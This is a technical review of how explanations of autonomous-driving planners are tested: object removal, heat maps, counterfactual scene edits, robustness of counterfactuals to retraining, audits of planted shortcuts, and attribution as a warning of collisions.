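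A third flaw involves a parked car that is about to pull out. The model slows down before the car moves, possibly because it recognises the arrangement of parked vehicles from training. When it is closer than 6 metres to the car, it plans to drive on at 36 km/h and would hit the car as it pulls out. A high removal score at a greater distance would show that the parked car affects the plan, but not whether the model is responding to the car's movement or to a familiar scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues exposed the flaw by varying the distance, which object removal alone doesn't do.

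### How heat maps work

For camera-based planners, the usual alternative to removing objects is a heat map laid over the image, which takes less work to produce. The simplest kind, called saliency, shows the gradient at each pixel, which is how strongly the output would respond to a very small change there. The output has to be a single number, so the researcher must first choose one, such as the planned speed after three seconds.

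The gradient can be zero for an object that has a large effect. Suppose a planner reduces speed by $\min(10,\ 20x)$ m/s, where $x$ runs from 0 for no pedestrian to 1 for a fully visible one. At $x = 1$ the braking is at its maximum, so making the pedestrian slightly fainter changes nothing and the gradient is zero, but removing the pedestrian changes the speed by 10 m/s.

Integrated gradients address this problem. *Smaller is Better*, a 2025 paper on AI in vehicles, describes the method as adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. For pixel $i$, with input $x$, baseline $x'$ and output $f$, the score is

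$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the pedestrian example this gives the full 10 m/s. The scores of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the baseline is the same picture with one object edited out, the total is the change caused by removing that object, but computing it this way takes many times as much computation as running the model once on the edited picture. With a black baseline, the scores divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the street and for a black picture, so their total doesn't measure the effect of removing the object.

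Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the grid is much coarser than the input image. In a standard ResNet-18, that layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so a traffic light can share a cell with the car beneath it.

Motzkus and Bernhard object that heat maps show which part of an image a model responds to but not what it has recognised there, and that they tend to highlight only the most prominent factor. A bright patch on a stopped car, for example, doesn't show whether the planner is responding to the car's brake lights or its position.

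### What tests on driving models measured

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University compared saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM with a form of object removal that scores each object by masking its bounding box. They used three small networks that take two camera frames and predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. To test each method, they masked growing parts of the picture, starting with what it ranked highest, and measured how similar the predictions remained to the original ones.

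The first number in each cell below is the area under the similarity curve, where a lower value means the masked parts mattered more to the prediction. The second is the average score, out of five, that licensed drivers gave the heat maps for how convincing they were.

| Method | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 30.9 / 4.20 | 40.0 / 3.52 | 33.4 / 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0 / 3.31 | 42.2 / 2.74 | 39.0 / 3.17 |
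| Grad-CAM | 41.1 / 3.25 | 47.3 / 2.91 | 38.6 / 3.20 |
| Saliency | 44.3 / 3.43 | 46.4 / 2.99 | 39.4 / 3.24 |

Object masking did best on all three networks, but the test favours it. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the method ranks objects by how much masking them changes the prediction, and the test then masks the top-ranked objects and measures the change. Even so, it was only slightly ahead of integrated gradients on two of the networks. The order of the other methods depended on the network. Integrated gradients clearly beat Grad-CAM on LRCN-18 but not on the 3D-CNN.

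The ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. Of the three pixel-based methods, people found saliency the most convincing on every network, although it did worst in the masking test on two of them. Only five people took part, and their ratings of these methods differed little.

In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints* (2024), the same group (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues) added two terms to a network's training objective to make its heat maps simpler and more focused on objects. One term rewards features that help to locate objects, and the other rewards a clear split between important and unimportant objects. They measured what share of the heat fell on objects and how widely the objects' scores varied. They also measured the ratio of people's ratings of the heat maps when the prediction was wrong to their ratings when it was right. The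 new training lowered this ratio, which is near 1 when the maps look equally convincing either way.

None of these measures tests whether a highlighted object changes the output. Zhang and colleagues argue that their maps are faithful because the network makes its prediction from the same attention-weighted features. But those features come late in the network, after the image layers have mixed each object with its surroundings. The comparison with the ordinary network also changes both the network and the explanation method, since they used Grad-CAM for the ordinary network and attention for the new one.

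### Whether heat maps agree with one another

Two heat maps can differ pixel by pixel and still highlight the same object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines networks that detect malaria in blood cells, compares two coarse methods, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and separately compares two finer ones, integrated gradients and SHAP. In one network, the coarse maps agreed at the centre of the parasite and differed near its edge. For the finer methods, both agreement and disagreement looked like scattered noise. In driving, a difference near the edge would often be harmless, because both maps would still highlight the same car.

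Comparing a heat map with object removal requires converting the map's pixel values into a score for each object, and the ranking of objects can depend on the conversion method. Suppose a bus covers 40,000 pixels with an average heat of 0.1, and a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels with an average of 0.9. Adding up the heat ranks the bus first, with 4,000 to the pedestrian's 1,800, while averaging it ranks the pedestrian first.

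*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that different heat map methods suit features of different sizes. It reports tests of how useful these heat maps are to people, in which saliency came last for a model that relied on the image background and first for one that relied on fine details of leaves. Grad-CAM and covering patches of the image worked best for the first model but were too coarse for the leaves. For a planner, one method might be better at picking out a distant traffic light and another at picking out a nearby bus.

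Some heat maps barely depend on the decision they are meant to explain. *CASE* (2025) compared the 5% of features that heat maps highlighted most for an image classifier's first and second choices of label. Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the two labels. If the same happened in a driving model, the maps for "accelerate" and "steer left" could look almost identical. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites earlier checks in which many heat maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Such maps are stable under retraining only because they don't depend on what the network has learned.

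### What a disagreement between two methods can show

Two methods can disagree about the same model and both be right, because they measure different things. For the fully visible pedestrian, the gradient is zero and the removal effect is 10 m/s. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, while removal measures the effect of deleting the pedestrian entirely. A disagreement reveals an error only if one score is meant to predict the other, as when an engineer uses attention to estimate what removing a car would do. In PlanT 2.0, removal measures that effect directly, so it can be used to check the estimate, within its noise floor. In a camera-based planner, the removal score can include the effect of a badly repainted street, so a heat map that disagrees with it could be more accurate.

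Disagreement between methods also doesn't show whether retraining would change the explanation, because both methods use the same weights. Agreement is weak evidence too if the methods share a bias. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM start from the same coarse features, and almost any method will identify the car ahead as important on an otherwise empty road.

In practice, attention and saliency are most useful for shortlisting objects to test by removal. Motzkus and Bernhard used gradients this way, shortlisting twice as many internal features as they intended to keep. A shortlist saves little time for a planner like PlanT, which takes about 11 milliseconds per run, because removing 30 objects one by one takes about a third of a second. It could save much more time with a model like Alpamayo 1, which may need hundreds of sampled paths for each edited image. The shortlist would have to be generous, because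 objects left off it would not be tested.

When attention and removal still disagree about an object, other changes to the scene can help explain why. In the intersection scene, attention highlighted the car leaving the junction, although removing it barely changed the plan. An engineer could make that car brake, or remove it together with the crossing car. If the plan still doesn't change, there is little reason to think the model uses the car. If the plan changes when the car brakes, the model does respond to it, and removing it had little effect only because it was already driving away.

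## Searching for the smallest change that alters the decision

An engineer can use an optimiser to search for the smallest plausible edit that changes the model's decision, instead of removing an object or making it brake. If a car stops for a pedestrian, the search can show how much further away the pedestrian would have to be for the car not to stop, which removing the pedestrian can't. But a search can have several equally good answers, and the smallest edits are often the first to stop changing the decision after the model is retrained.

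### A decision term and a distance term

Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the original image and $y$ the target decision, such as "drive on" for a car that stopped. The usual search looks for the edited image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}}\bigl(M(x'),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(x',\,x)$$

The decision term is large while the model still chooses to stop, and it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in driving on. The distance term grows with the size of the edit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the distance term, the optimiser can change far more than it needs to. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues) tested this on a classifier that recognises smiles. With the distance term, 97.6% of the edited photographs still passed as the same person, compared with 65.2% without it.

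If the optimiser edits pixels directly, it tends to produce an adversarial example, a change too faint for people to see that still flips the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, so the objective alone can't exclude adversarial examples. Methods for street scenes therefore use a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The optimiser usually changes $z$ instead of the pixels, and the driving model receives $G(z)$.

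### Moving and repainting objects with OCTET

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues) uses a generator that builds a street scene from 40 elliptical blobs, most of which correspond to a single element of the scene. Each blob has two position coordinates, a scale, an aspect ratio, a rotation and a vector that describes its appearance. A blob disappears if its scale falls to zero or below, so the search can also add or remove objects. The generator learned these blobs without object labels from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving scenes.

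OCTET first has to find the blobs that reproduce the original photograph. An encoder network makes an initial guess, and an optimiser refines it until the generated picture looks like the photograph and produces similar internal values in the model under test. A second optimisation then changes the blobs to reach the target decision, with the distance term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{k=1}^{40}\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^{0}\rVert_1 + \lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{0}\rVert_1$$

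Here $\phi_k$ contains the five spatial numbers of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ is its appearance vector, and the superscript 0 marks the values for the original scene. The generator then renders the changed blobs as an image. All network weights stay fixed.

Zemni and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts from one image whether a car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The classifier does not plan a path. In one scene, it predicted that the car could turn left. The unrestricted search reversed this prediction by moving parked cars on the left closer. When the researchers let the search change only a yellow car, it moved that car to the left, and when they let it change only the road, it added a double line. Removing objects would not have revealed the effect of the double line, because the original scene didn't have one.

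### Fixed layouts in STEEX and heat maps in SAFE

STEEX, OCTET's predecessor, keeps the outline of every region fixed and changes only its appearance. It has one appearance code for each class, such as road or building, so all the cars in a scene share a code. It can switch off a car's brake lights but can't move the car. It reached the target decision in more than 99.5% of cases.

In one scene, STEEX changed the classifier's decision from stop to go by turning a traffic light green and switching off the brake lights of the car ahead. When Jacob and colleagues restricted the search to the traffic light, the decision still flipped, even though the stopped car was blocking the way. The first edit had therefore changed more than necessary. In other scenes, a green or red gleam on a building was enough to flip the decision.

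*SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator to flip decisions directly and penalises it for changing pixels that a Grad-CAM heat map marks as unimportant. The generator flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 55.1% for the type of generator it builds on. Samadi and colleagues argue that the heat map leads to edits near the model's decision boundary, where its decision changes, but they don't measure the distance to that boundary. Their comparison with STEEX and OCTET also uses published figures for larger images. In one example, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a car and turned a street sign into a green traffic light, which is unlikely to be the smallest edit that works.

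### Editing a scene description with DRIV-EX

Some planners receive the scene as text. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) search for small edits to this text. They use LC-LLM, a language-model planner fine-tuned on highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. The planner's input lists the car's own speed, acceleration, size and recent positions, and the type, speed and distance of each nearby vehicle. It outputs "keep lane", "left lane change" or "right lane change", followed by four future positions.

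An optimiser can't change a word by a small amount, so DRIV-EX alternates between vectors and words:

1. It represents each piece of text by a vector and shifts the vectors in the direction that makes the target decision more likely.
2. It finds the real words closest to the shifted vectors. Used directly, these often produce garbled text.
3. A second language model, trained on driving descriptions, rewrites the scene with a preference for words close to the shifted vectors and to the original text.
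4. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX keeps the version most similar to the original among those that flip the decision.

The search targets only the word that states the decision, on the assumption that the planned positions will follow from it. The positions matched the new decision in 100% of cases for the planner based on Llama 3, 91.8% for Mistral and 90.0% for Qwen2.5.

For the main test, Cardiel and colleagues chose scenes where the recorded manoeuvre could have led to a collision but the planner had chosen a safe one. The search then tried to make the planner choose the dangerous manoeuvre. A search succeeded only if the decision flipped, the text kept its fixed format and its similarity to the original was at least 95%. Two random descriptions are 86.4% similar on average, while a description with one item changed is about 98.9% similar to the original.

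| Planner based on | Decision flipped | Successful edits | Successful edits leading to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9% | 34.4% | 22.2% |

The strongest competing method flipped at least 94% of decisions on each planner but succeeded in only 30% to 49% of cases, because many of its edits were garbled or too large. The percentages imply test sets of just 75, 49 and 90 scenes. Each planner had its own set of scenes, chosen based on its predictions, so the table doesn't show that one planner is easier to mislead than another.

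Cardiel and colleagues also trained planners with known flaws. In one planner, the car's own type (car or truck) revealed the direction of a lane change. DRIV-EX changed the type in 89.5% of 19 successful edits and changed other items 8.0% of the time. In another planner, the last digit of the other vehicles' speeds revealed the decision. DRIV-EX changed 52.9% of these digits, and about 64% of the changed digits became one of the three that signalled the target decision. Random changes would do so about a third of the time. The edits therefore reflect what the planner uses, at least when it has a strong shortcut.

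On the ordinary planner, the results are harder to interpret. More than half of the successful edits that turned "keep lane" into a dangerous "right lane change" altered the car's sideways speed. Cardiel and colleagues call this a shortcut that the planner puts ahead of safety, but sideways speed is also a sensible cue, because a car drifting to the right is often already changing lanes. When they retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration, collisions in its plans fell only from 753 to 736. They appear to have trained each version once, and a different training seed could perhaps produce a difference of that size.

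DRIV-EX can't add or delete text, so it can't remove a vehicle from the description. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with removal scores.

### Several edits of the same size

Jacob and colleagues note that many changes could flip a driving decision, including a new light colour, different road markings or an added pedestrian. Often no single edit is clearly the smallest. Suppose a planner drives on when $a + b \geq 1$, where $a$ is how far the search has turned a red light green and $b$ is how far it has dimmed the brake lights of the car ahead, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the search measures an edit's size by summing the changes, as in OCTET, every edit with $a + b = 1$ is the same size, and the optimiser's starting point can determine which one it finds.

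STEEX adds up squared changes instead. Changing both lights halfway gives a total of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, while changing only one of them completely gives 1, so this search has a single best answer, which changes both. This could explain why STEEX changed both the traffic light and the brake lights when changing the traffic light alone was enough.

The choice of distance also affects how much an explanation changes after retraining. Suppose one planner drives on when $a + 0.99b \geq 1$ and its retrained copy does so when $0.99a + b \geq 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the traffic light and the brake lights. With summed changes, the smallest edit switches from the traffic light alone to the brake lights alone. With squared changes, it barely moves, from (0.505, 0.500) to (0.500, 0.505). A distance that favours few changes gives explanations that are easier to read, but a tiny difference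 between models can change which object is edited.

The generator limits which edits the search can find. For the same "forward" and "stop" decisions, the full version of OCTET changed the distance to the car in front, while a version that could alter only appearance changed the brake lights. Both cues affected the classifier, but running only one version would have revealed only one of them. OCTET's distance measure adds changes in position to changes in appearance, which have no common unit. If it weighted movement twice as heavily, the search might repaint a car instead of moving it.

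Samadi and colleagues ran their experiments with five seeds but report only averages, so their results don't show whether the same picture received the same edit each time. Choosing edits from a fixed list avoids some of this variation. Gagvani and colleagues had a vision-language model choose at most one edit per scene from a short list, and they skipped scenes where nothing on the list applied. This method is easier to repeat than an open search, but the edit it selects isn't necessarily the smallest change that would alter the decision.

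### When the decision boundary moves

A counterfactual is valid for a model if it produces the target decision there. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, define its invalidation rate as the probability that a retrained model decides differently on the same edited input:

$$\mathrm{IV}(x_c) = \Pr_{\theta'}\bigl[F(x_c;\theta') \neq F(x_c;\theta)\bigr]$$

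Here $x_c$ is the counterfactual, $F$ gives the decision, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after retraining. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the complementary measure, validity after retraining, which is the percentage of counterfactuals that still change the decision once the model has been retrained.

Suppose a planner stops for a pedestrian who is less than 2.00 m from the lane and otherwise drives on. If the pedestrian is 1.50 m away, a search for the smallest edit that changes the decision moves them to 2.01 m, just past the boundary. Retraining then shifts the boundary to 2.05 m. The new planner stops for the pedestrian at 2.01 m, so the counterfactual is no longer valid, although the two planners behave almost identically.

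The table below shows how often this would happen if retrained boundaries were normally distributed with a mean of 2.00 m and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The last column gives the weight $\lambda$ that leads to each edit. It assumes that the planner's probability of driving on at distance $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-10(x-2)})$, the decision term is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the distance term is the edit size in metres.

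| Pedestrian moved to | Edit size | Share of retrained planners that still stop | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 m | 0.51 m | 46% | 4.75 |
| 2.10 m | 0.60 m | 16% | 2.69 |
| 2.20 m | 0.70 m | 2.3% | 1.19 |
| 2.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.1% | 0.47 |

A low $\lambda$ moves the edit further past the boundary and makes it more robust. But the larger edit describes the original planner less precisely, since that planner would have driven on if the pedestrian had been only about half a metre further away.

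Much of the research on this problem concerns people who act on an explanation, such as a loan applicant who pays off a debt and applies again after the bank has updated its model. If the update invalidates the counterfactual, the applicant may be rejected despite following the explanation. In driving, robustness matters mainly when engineers keep an edited scene as a test for later versions of the model. A scene at 2.01 m would fail after many harmless updates, whereas one at 2.30 m would usually fail only after a larger change in behaviour. A scene without the pedestrian would also pass after small boundary shifts, but it wouldn't show where the boundary lies.

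### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

Black and colleagues trained one base network on each of six tabular data sets, searched for counterfactuals with three methods, and tested them on 100 retrained networks that differed only in the random seed. The first method searches within a growing radius of the original input until the decision flips. The second starts from that result and searches nearby for a more stable point. The third restricts the search to inputs that resemble real data. The first number in each cell below is the share of tests in which the counterfactual failed, and the second is the average size of the edit.

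| Data set | Growing radius | Stable neighbour | Close to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 61% / 1.02 | 12% / 3.03 | 35% / 7.15 |
| Seizures | 94% / 1.36 | 16% / 3.60 | 11% / 13.66 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 9% / 0.08 | 0% / 0.22 | 6% / 1.07 |
| Warfarin dosing | 12% / 0.31 | 2% / 0.50 | 1% / 2.62 |
| US home credit | 11% / 0.32 | 0% / 1.79 | 15% / 1.35 |
| Taiwanese credit | 24% / 0.75 | 11% / 2.78 | 20% / 4.24 |

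The stable edits were 1.6 to 5.6 times as large as the edits they started from. On the seizure data, retraining from the same initial weights with one training example left out also invalidated 94% of the counterfactuals from the growing-radius search.

Edit size alone predicted robustness poorly, accounting for at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates on any data set. The pedestrian example has only one boundary, so moving further past it always makes the edit more robust, but a neural network can have several boundaries. If the planner also stops for people waiting at a bus stop 2.60 m from the lane, moving the pedestrian to 2.59 m instead of 2.30 m makes the edit larger but less robust.

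Black and colleagues therefore look for a point where the network is confident and where its output doesn't change sharply nearby. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from a counterfactual $x_c$ and looks within a radius $\delta$ for the point $x'$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t\,x')\,dt$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's confidence in the target decision. The integral is large if confidence stays high along much of the line from an all-zero input to $x'$. The theorem behind this idea covers only changes to the network's last layer and doesn't directly limit the invalidation rate, so the support for full retraining comes from the experiments. For a camera image, the line would start from a black picture, and a planner's confidence along it might reveal little about nearby street scenes.

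The experiments also show that a search may miss the smallest edit. On the German credit data, a method designed to minimise straight-line distance produced edits averaging 4.49, over four times the average from the growing-radius search. The averages may cover somewhat different cases, but a gap that large suggests the optimiser often stopped far from the smallest edit.

Some later methods offer formal guarantees. One such guarantee, Δ-robustness, requires a counterfactual to stay valid for every model within a bounded change. If the bound applies to the weights, it may exclude a model trained from a new seed, whose weights can be completely different even if it behaves almost the same. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six robust methods and two standard ones on four tabular data sets and eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change,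 and guarantees for bounded weight changes were of little use in predicting robustness to retraining. According to the study, robustness should be judged together with edit size and coverage, the share of cases in which a method finds a counterfactual. A method that finds none in difficult cases can look very robust on the rest.

### Testing validity on driving models

None of the driving studies discussed here measures how often search-based counterfactuals fail after retraining. Jacob and colleagues compared explanations across models, but these were face classifiers that were each given only the top, middle or bottom of the photographs. The edits changed hair for the top classifier, wrinkles for the middle one, and facial hair and the neck for the bottom one. This shows that the explanations can reflect large, deliberate differences between models, but not how much they would vary between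 training seeds.

A first test could retrain the driving classifier with several seeds, show each copy OCTET's existing counterfactual images, and count how often the copies still make the target decision. The test should include only scenes where all the copies agree about the original photograph. Each copy should also see the generator's unedited reconstruction of the scene, because flaws in the reconstruction alone could flip a decision. The same approach would work for DRIV-EX. Cardiel and colleagues fine-tuned seven planners in about 500 GPU hours, or roughly 70 hours each, so retraining a handful of copies would be practical.

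An end-to-end planner is harder to test because it outputs a path instead of a yes-or-no decision. The experimenter first has to set a threshold, such as counting the car as stopping if its planned speed after three seconds is below 1 m/s. Planners that slow to 1.1 m/s and 0.9 m/s would then count as making opposite decisions, despite planning almost the same path. Reporting the planned speeds along with the decisions would show when a counterfactual has failed only because the speed fell just on the other side of the threshold.

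Models that sample their paths, such as Alpamayo 1, add another problem. Suppose an edit leaves the planner with only a 5% chance of driving on. If the search tries 20 such edits and draws one path for each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. The experimenter should therefore check the chosen edit with many new draws on the original model before testing it on a retrained one. Otherwise, an edit that succeeded only through a lucky draw would look like a counterfactual that had failed to survive retraining.

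## Testing explanations before they serve as safety evidence

A safety assessor can't check an explanation of a real planner against the correct explanation, because nobody knows it in advance. Researchers can instead build a planner with a known flaw and test whether the explanation method finds it.

### Planted shortcuts in SpurGen

Guo and colleagues built such a test, SpurGen, for their audit method CADET. It generates 400 simple scenes in sun, rain or darkness. Each has roadside trees and a road user approaching the car's path, and many also have a mailbox or a billboard. The planner is a mock with fixed braking rules, not a trained network. It brakes for hazards in or about to enter its path, but it also has two deliberate faults that make it brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunny scenes. The planner relies unjustifiably on 255 of the 1,781 objects in the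 scenes.

CADET looks for objects that affect the plan but have no physical reason to. It first removes each object, measures how far the plan changes, and divides by the largest change in the scene. This gives an influence $\tilde{I}_i$ between 0 and 1. It then rates how plausible it is that the object matters:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence in the object, $\pi_i$ is how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path, and $\tau_i$ rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users. The reliance score combines the two:

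$$\mathrm{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1-\rho_i)(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, but it had no effect in the SpurGen test. CADET flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5 and its $\rho_i$ is below 0.6. The average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79, so CADET flags it. The average pedestrian has a similar influence, 0.74, but a plausibility of 0.82, so CADET does not flag it.

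Guo and colleagues compared this score with three simpler rules. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean).

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET's reliance score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

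The removal scores matched the planner's actual rules, even though the influence rule had low precision. Mailboxes had a high average influence, while trees averaged 0.01. Most of the false alarms were real hazards, for which the planner was right to brake. A removal score measures what a planner responds to, and an assessor needs a separate standard to judge whether the planner should respond to it.

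The third rule fails for a different reason. The mock planner brakes for mailboxes in all conditions, so their influence looks as steady as a real cause's. The rule also flags pedestrians, because the planner drives more cautiously around them at night.

SpurGen is an easy test for CADET. The mock planner classifies hazards as real using their time to collision and their position relative to the car's path, the same two quantities CADET uses to rate plausibility. The test also has no images to repaint, no randomly sampled paths and no network that mixes information about different objects. Even so, CADET's F1 depends on how strong the planted faults are. It fell to 0.61 on a version of the planner that relied on them only weakly, although the best competing rule reached only 0.33.

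### How a stability test can guarantee its own result

CADET can also mask the objects it flags, so the planner replans without them. To test whether masking makes the planner more stable, Guo and colleagues first considered deleting all the physically implausible objects and measuring how much the plan changes. The score is 1 minus the average change, so 1.00 means the plan never changed.

A repair can pass this test automatically if it masks the same objects that the test deletes. Suppose a scene has ten objects, and a repair masks the six with a plausibility below 0.2. The test then deletes every object with a plausibility below 0.2. The repair has already hidden those six from the planner, so the plan stays the same and the score is 1.00. The score would still be 1.00 if one of the six were a pedestrian who had wrongly been given a low plausibility.

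Guo and colleagues therefore designed two other tests. The first deletes irrelevant objects, meaning those that the scene generator's records show standing still well clear of the car's path. The second inserts a new irrelevant object and repeats the whole procedure, including the audit and the masking, to see whether the plan changes. Nobody could have fitted the masking to this object, because it didn't exist during the first audit.

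| Masking rule | Delete implausible objects | Delete known irrelevant objects | Insert a new object | Share of objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | – |
| All implausible objects | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Objects flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

CADET scores lower on the insertion test than on the circular test, and the gap grows to 0.064 on a planner that relies heavily on the planted faults. CADET flagged only 80% of the inserted objects, mostly because the others had an influence below its threshold.

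A repair can still score well on the insertion test by deleting most of the scene, even though inserting an object removes the guaranteed score of 1.00. The rule that masks two thirds of all objects scored 0.993, and a rule that masked everything would score 1.00 because it would also mask the new object. Both cases conflict with Guo and colleagues' description of the test as one that no masking rule can satisfy by deletion.

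For this reason, Guo and colleagues also measured how often the plan reacts in the right direction when a real hazard changes, for example when a car ahead starts to brake. Masking the most influential objects cut this share from 0.69 to 0.17. Masking all implausible objects left it at 0.69. This rule scores very well on both measures, but it is useless for finding out what the planner wrongly relies on, because 72% of the objects it masked had never affected the planner.

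Zhang and colleagues' comparison of object masking with heat maps had a similar circularity, which favoured masking. A test that inserts an object would help. If a new litter bin on a distant pavement doesn't change the plan, the bin should score near zero and the ranking of the other objects should stay the same.

### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues applied the same score to SparseDrive, a real pretrained planner, by zeroing 4,016 detected road users in 81 nuScenes frames. On average, the road users that counted as relevant had 9.5 times as much influence as the others, which suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to road users that can matter.

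No record exists of which road users matter in these frames, so the conclusion depends on the plausibility rule. The rule gives a plausibility of about zero to a pedestrian who stands still at the kerb, four metres to the side of the car's path, so a careful planner that slows down for this pedestrian would seem to have a fault. Other road users can also carry information without being a hazard. If the cars in the next lane all brake, a good driver may slow down for whatever their drivers have seen.

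The rule also mixes danger with the detector's confidence. With a type weight of 1, a car that partly overlaps the planned path ($\pi_i = 0.4$) and has a detection confidence of 0.4 gets a plausibility of 0.16, which puts it among the irrelevant objects. If the confidence rises to 0.9, the same car gets 0.36 and no longer counts as irrelevant.

CADET flagged an average of 1.63 road users per frame, but some flags would appear even if the planner had no fault. Because CADET divides each road user's influence by the largest in the frame, the most influential one always scores 1, however little it moved the plan. CADET flags this road user whenever its plausibility is below 0.5. One of the paper's analyses counts only 64 relevant road users across the 81 frames, so at least 17 frames had none. In those frames, CADET would probably flag a road user even if the planner ignored all the traffic.

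The same problem affects a comparison that Guo and colleagues call a direct sign of causal confusion. The flagged road users had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the relevant ones. But CADET flagged road users partly for their high influence, while the relevant ones include cars that hardly affected the plan. The comparison would be fairer with an absolute threshold based on how much zeroing changes the plan when no road user is present.

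Masking the flagged road users raised the stability score only from 0.887 to 0.896. This was the circular version of the score, because the other two tests need objects known to be irrelevant. The average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues interpret these small changes as evidence that distance from the recorded path can't detect unjustified reliance. The changes would also fit a planner that made modest but sensible use of some flagged road users.

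### Attribution as a warning of planning errors

If attribution reflects how a planner works, unusual patterns in it might give a warning of bad plans. Testing this requires a record of which plans were bad, but not a known correct explanation. Yang and colleagues ran this test with the region-based search they had applied to three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They used public weights and all 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

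They reduced the heat maps for the six cameras to three numbers:

- Entropy measures how widely the heat spreads over all the pixels. With $p$ as each pixel's share of the total heat, it is $H = -\sum p\log p$, which is low if a few pixels hold most of the heat.
- Spatial variance measures how far the heat lies from its centre within each camera image.
- The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the heat is divided between the cameras. It is 0 if all six have the same amount and 0.83 if one camera has all of it.

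The idea was that a planner might be fragile if its path depends on one small area or one camera. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the three numbers into a risk score for collisions. They counted a collision whenever the planned path crossed an obstacle's recorded position. They rated the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without a collision. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

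| Basis of the risk score | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spatial variance | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| All three, with RISE heat maps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Number and layout of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |

The combined score reached about 0.77 on all three planners, and about the same on scenes not used to fit the regression. But the best single measure was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance for GenAD. An engineer therefore couldn't reuse UniAD's entropy warning threshold for GenAD. Since the study includes only one set of weights per planner, the best measure might also change when a planner is retrained.

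Yang and colleagues also replaced their heat maps with maps from RISE, a method that repeatedly masks random parts of the image and averages the results. The AUROC fell to an average of 0.67, and the best single measure for GenAD changed from spatial variance to the Gini coefficient. The link between attribution and risk appeared with both methods but was weaker with RISE. The random masks may have added noise to the RISE maps, which would weaken any link.

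Crowded scenes might produce both unusual heat maps and bad plans, so Yang and colleagues checked whether simple facts about the scene could explain the result. The number and layout of objects predicted collisions less accurately than the heat maps did. They then tried ten other facts, including the car's speed. Together, these scored 0.702 on BridgeAD and 0.689 on UniAD. On GenAD they scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance, although speed alone scored 0.648. A regression that includes speed should normally do at least as well as speed alone on the data used to fit it, so the GenAD comparison may contain an error.

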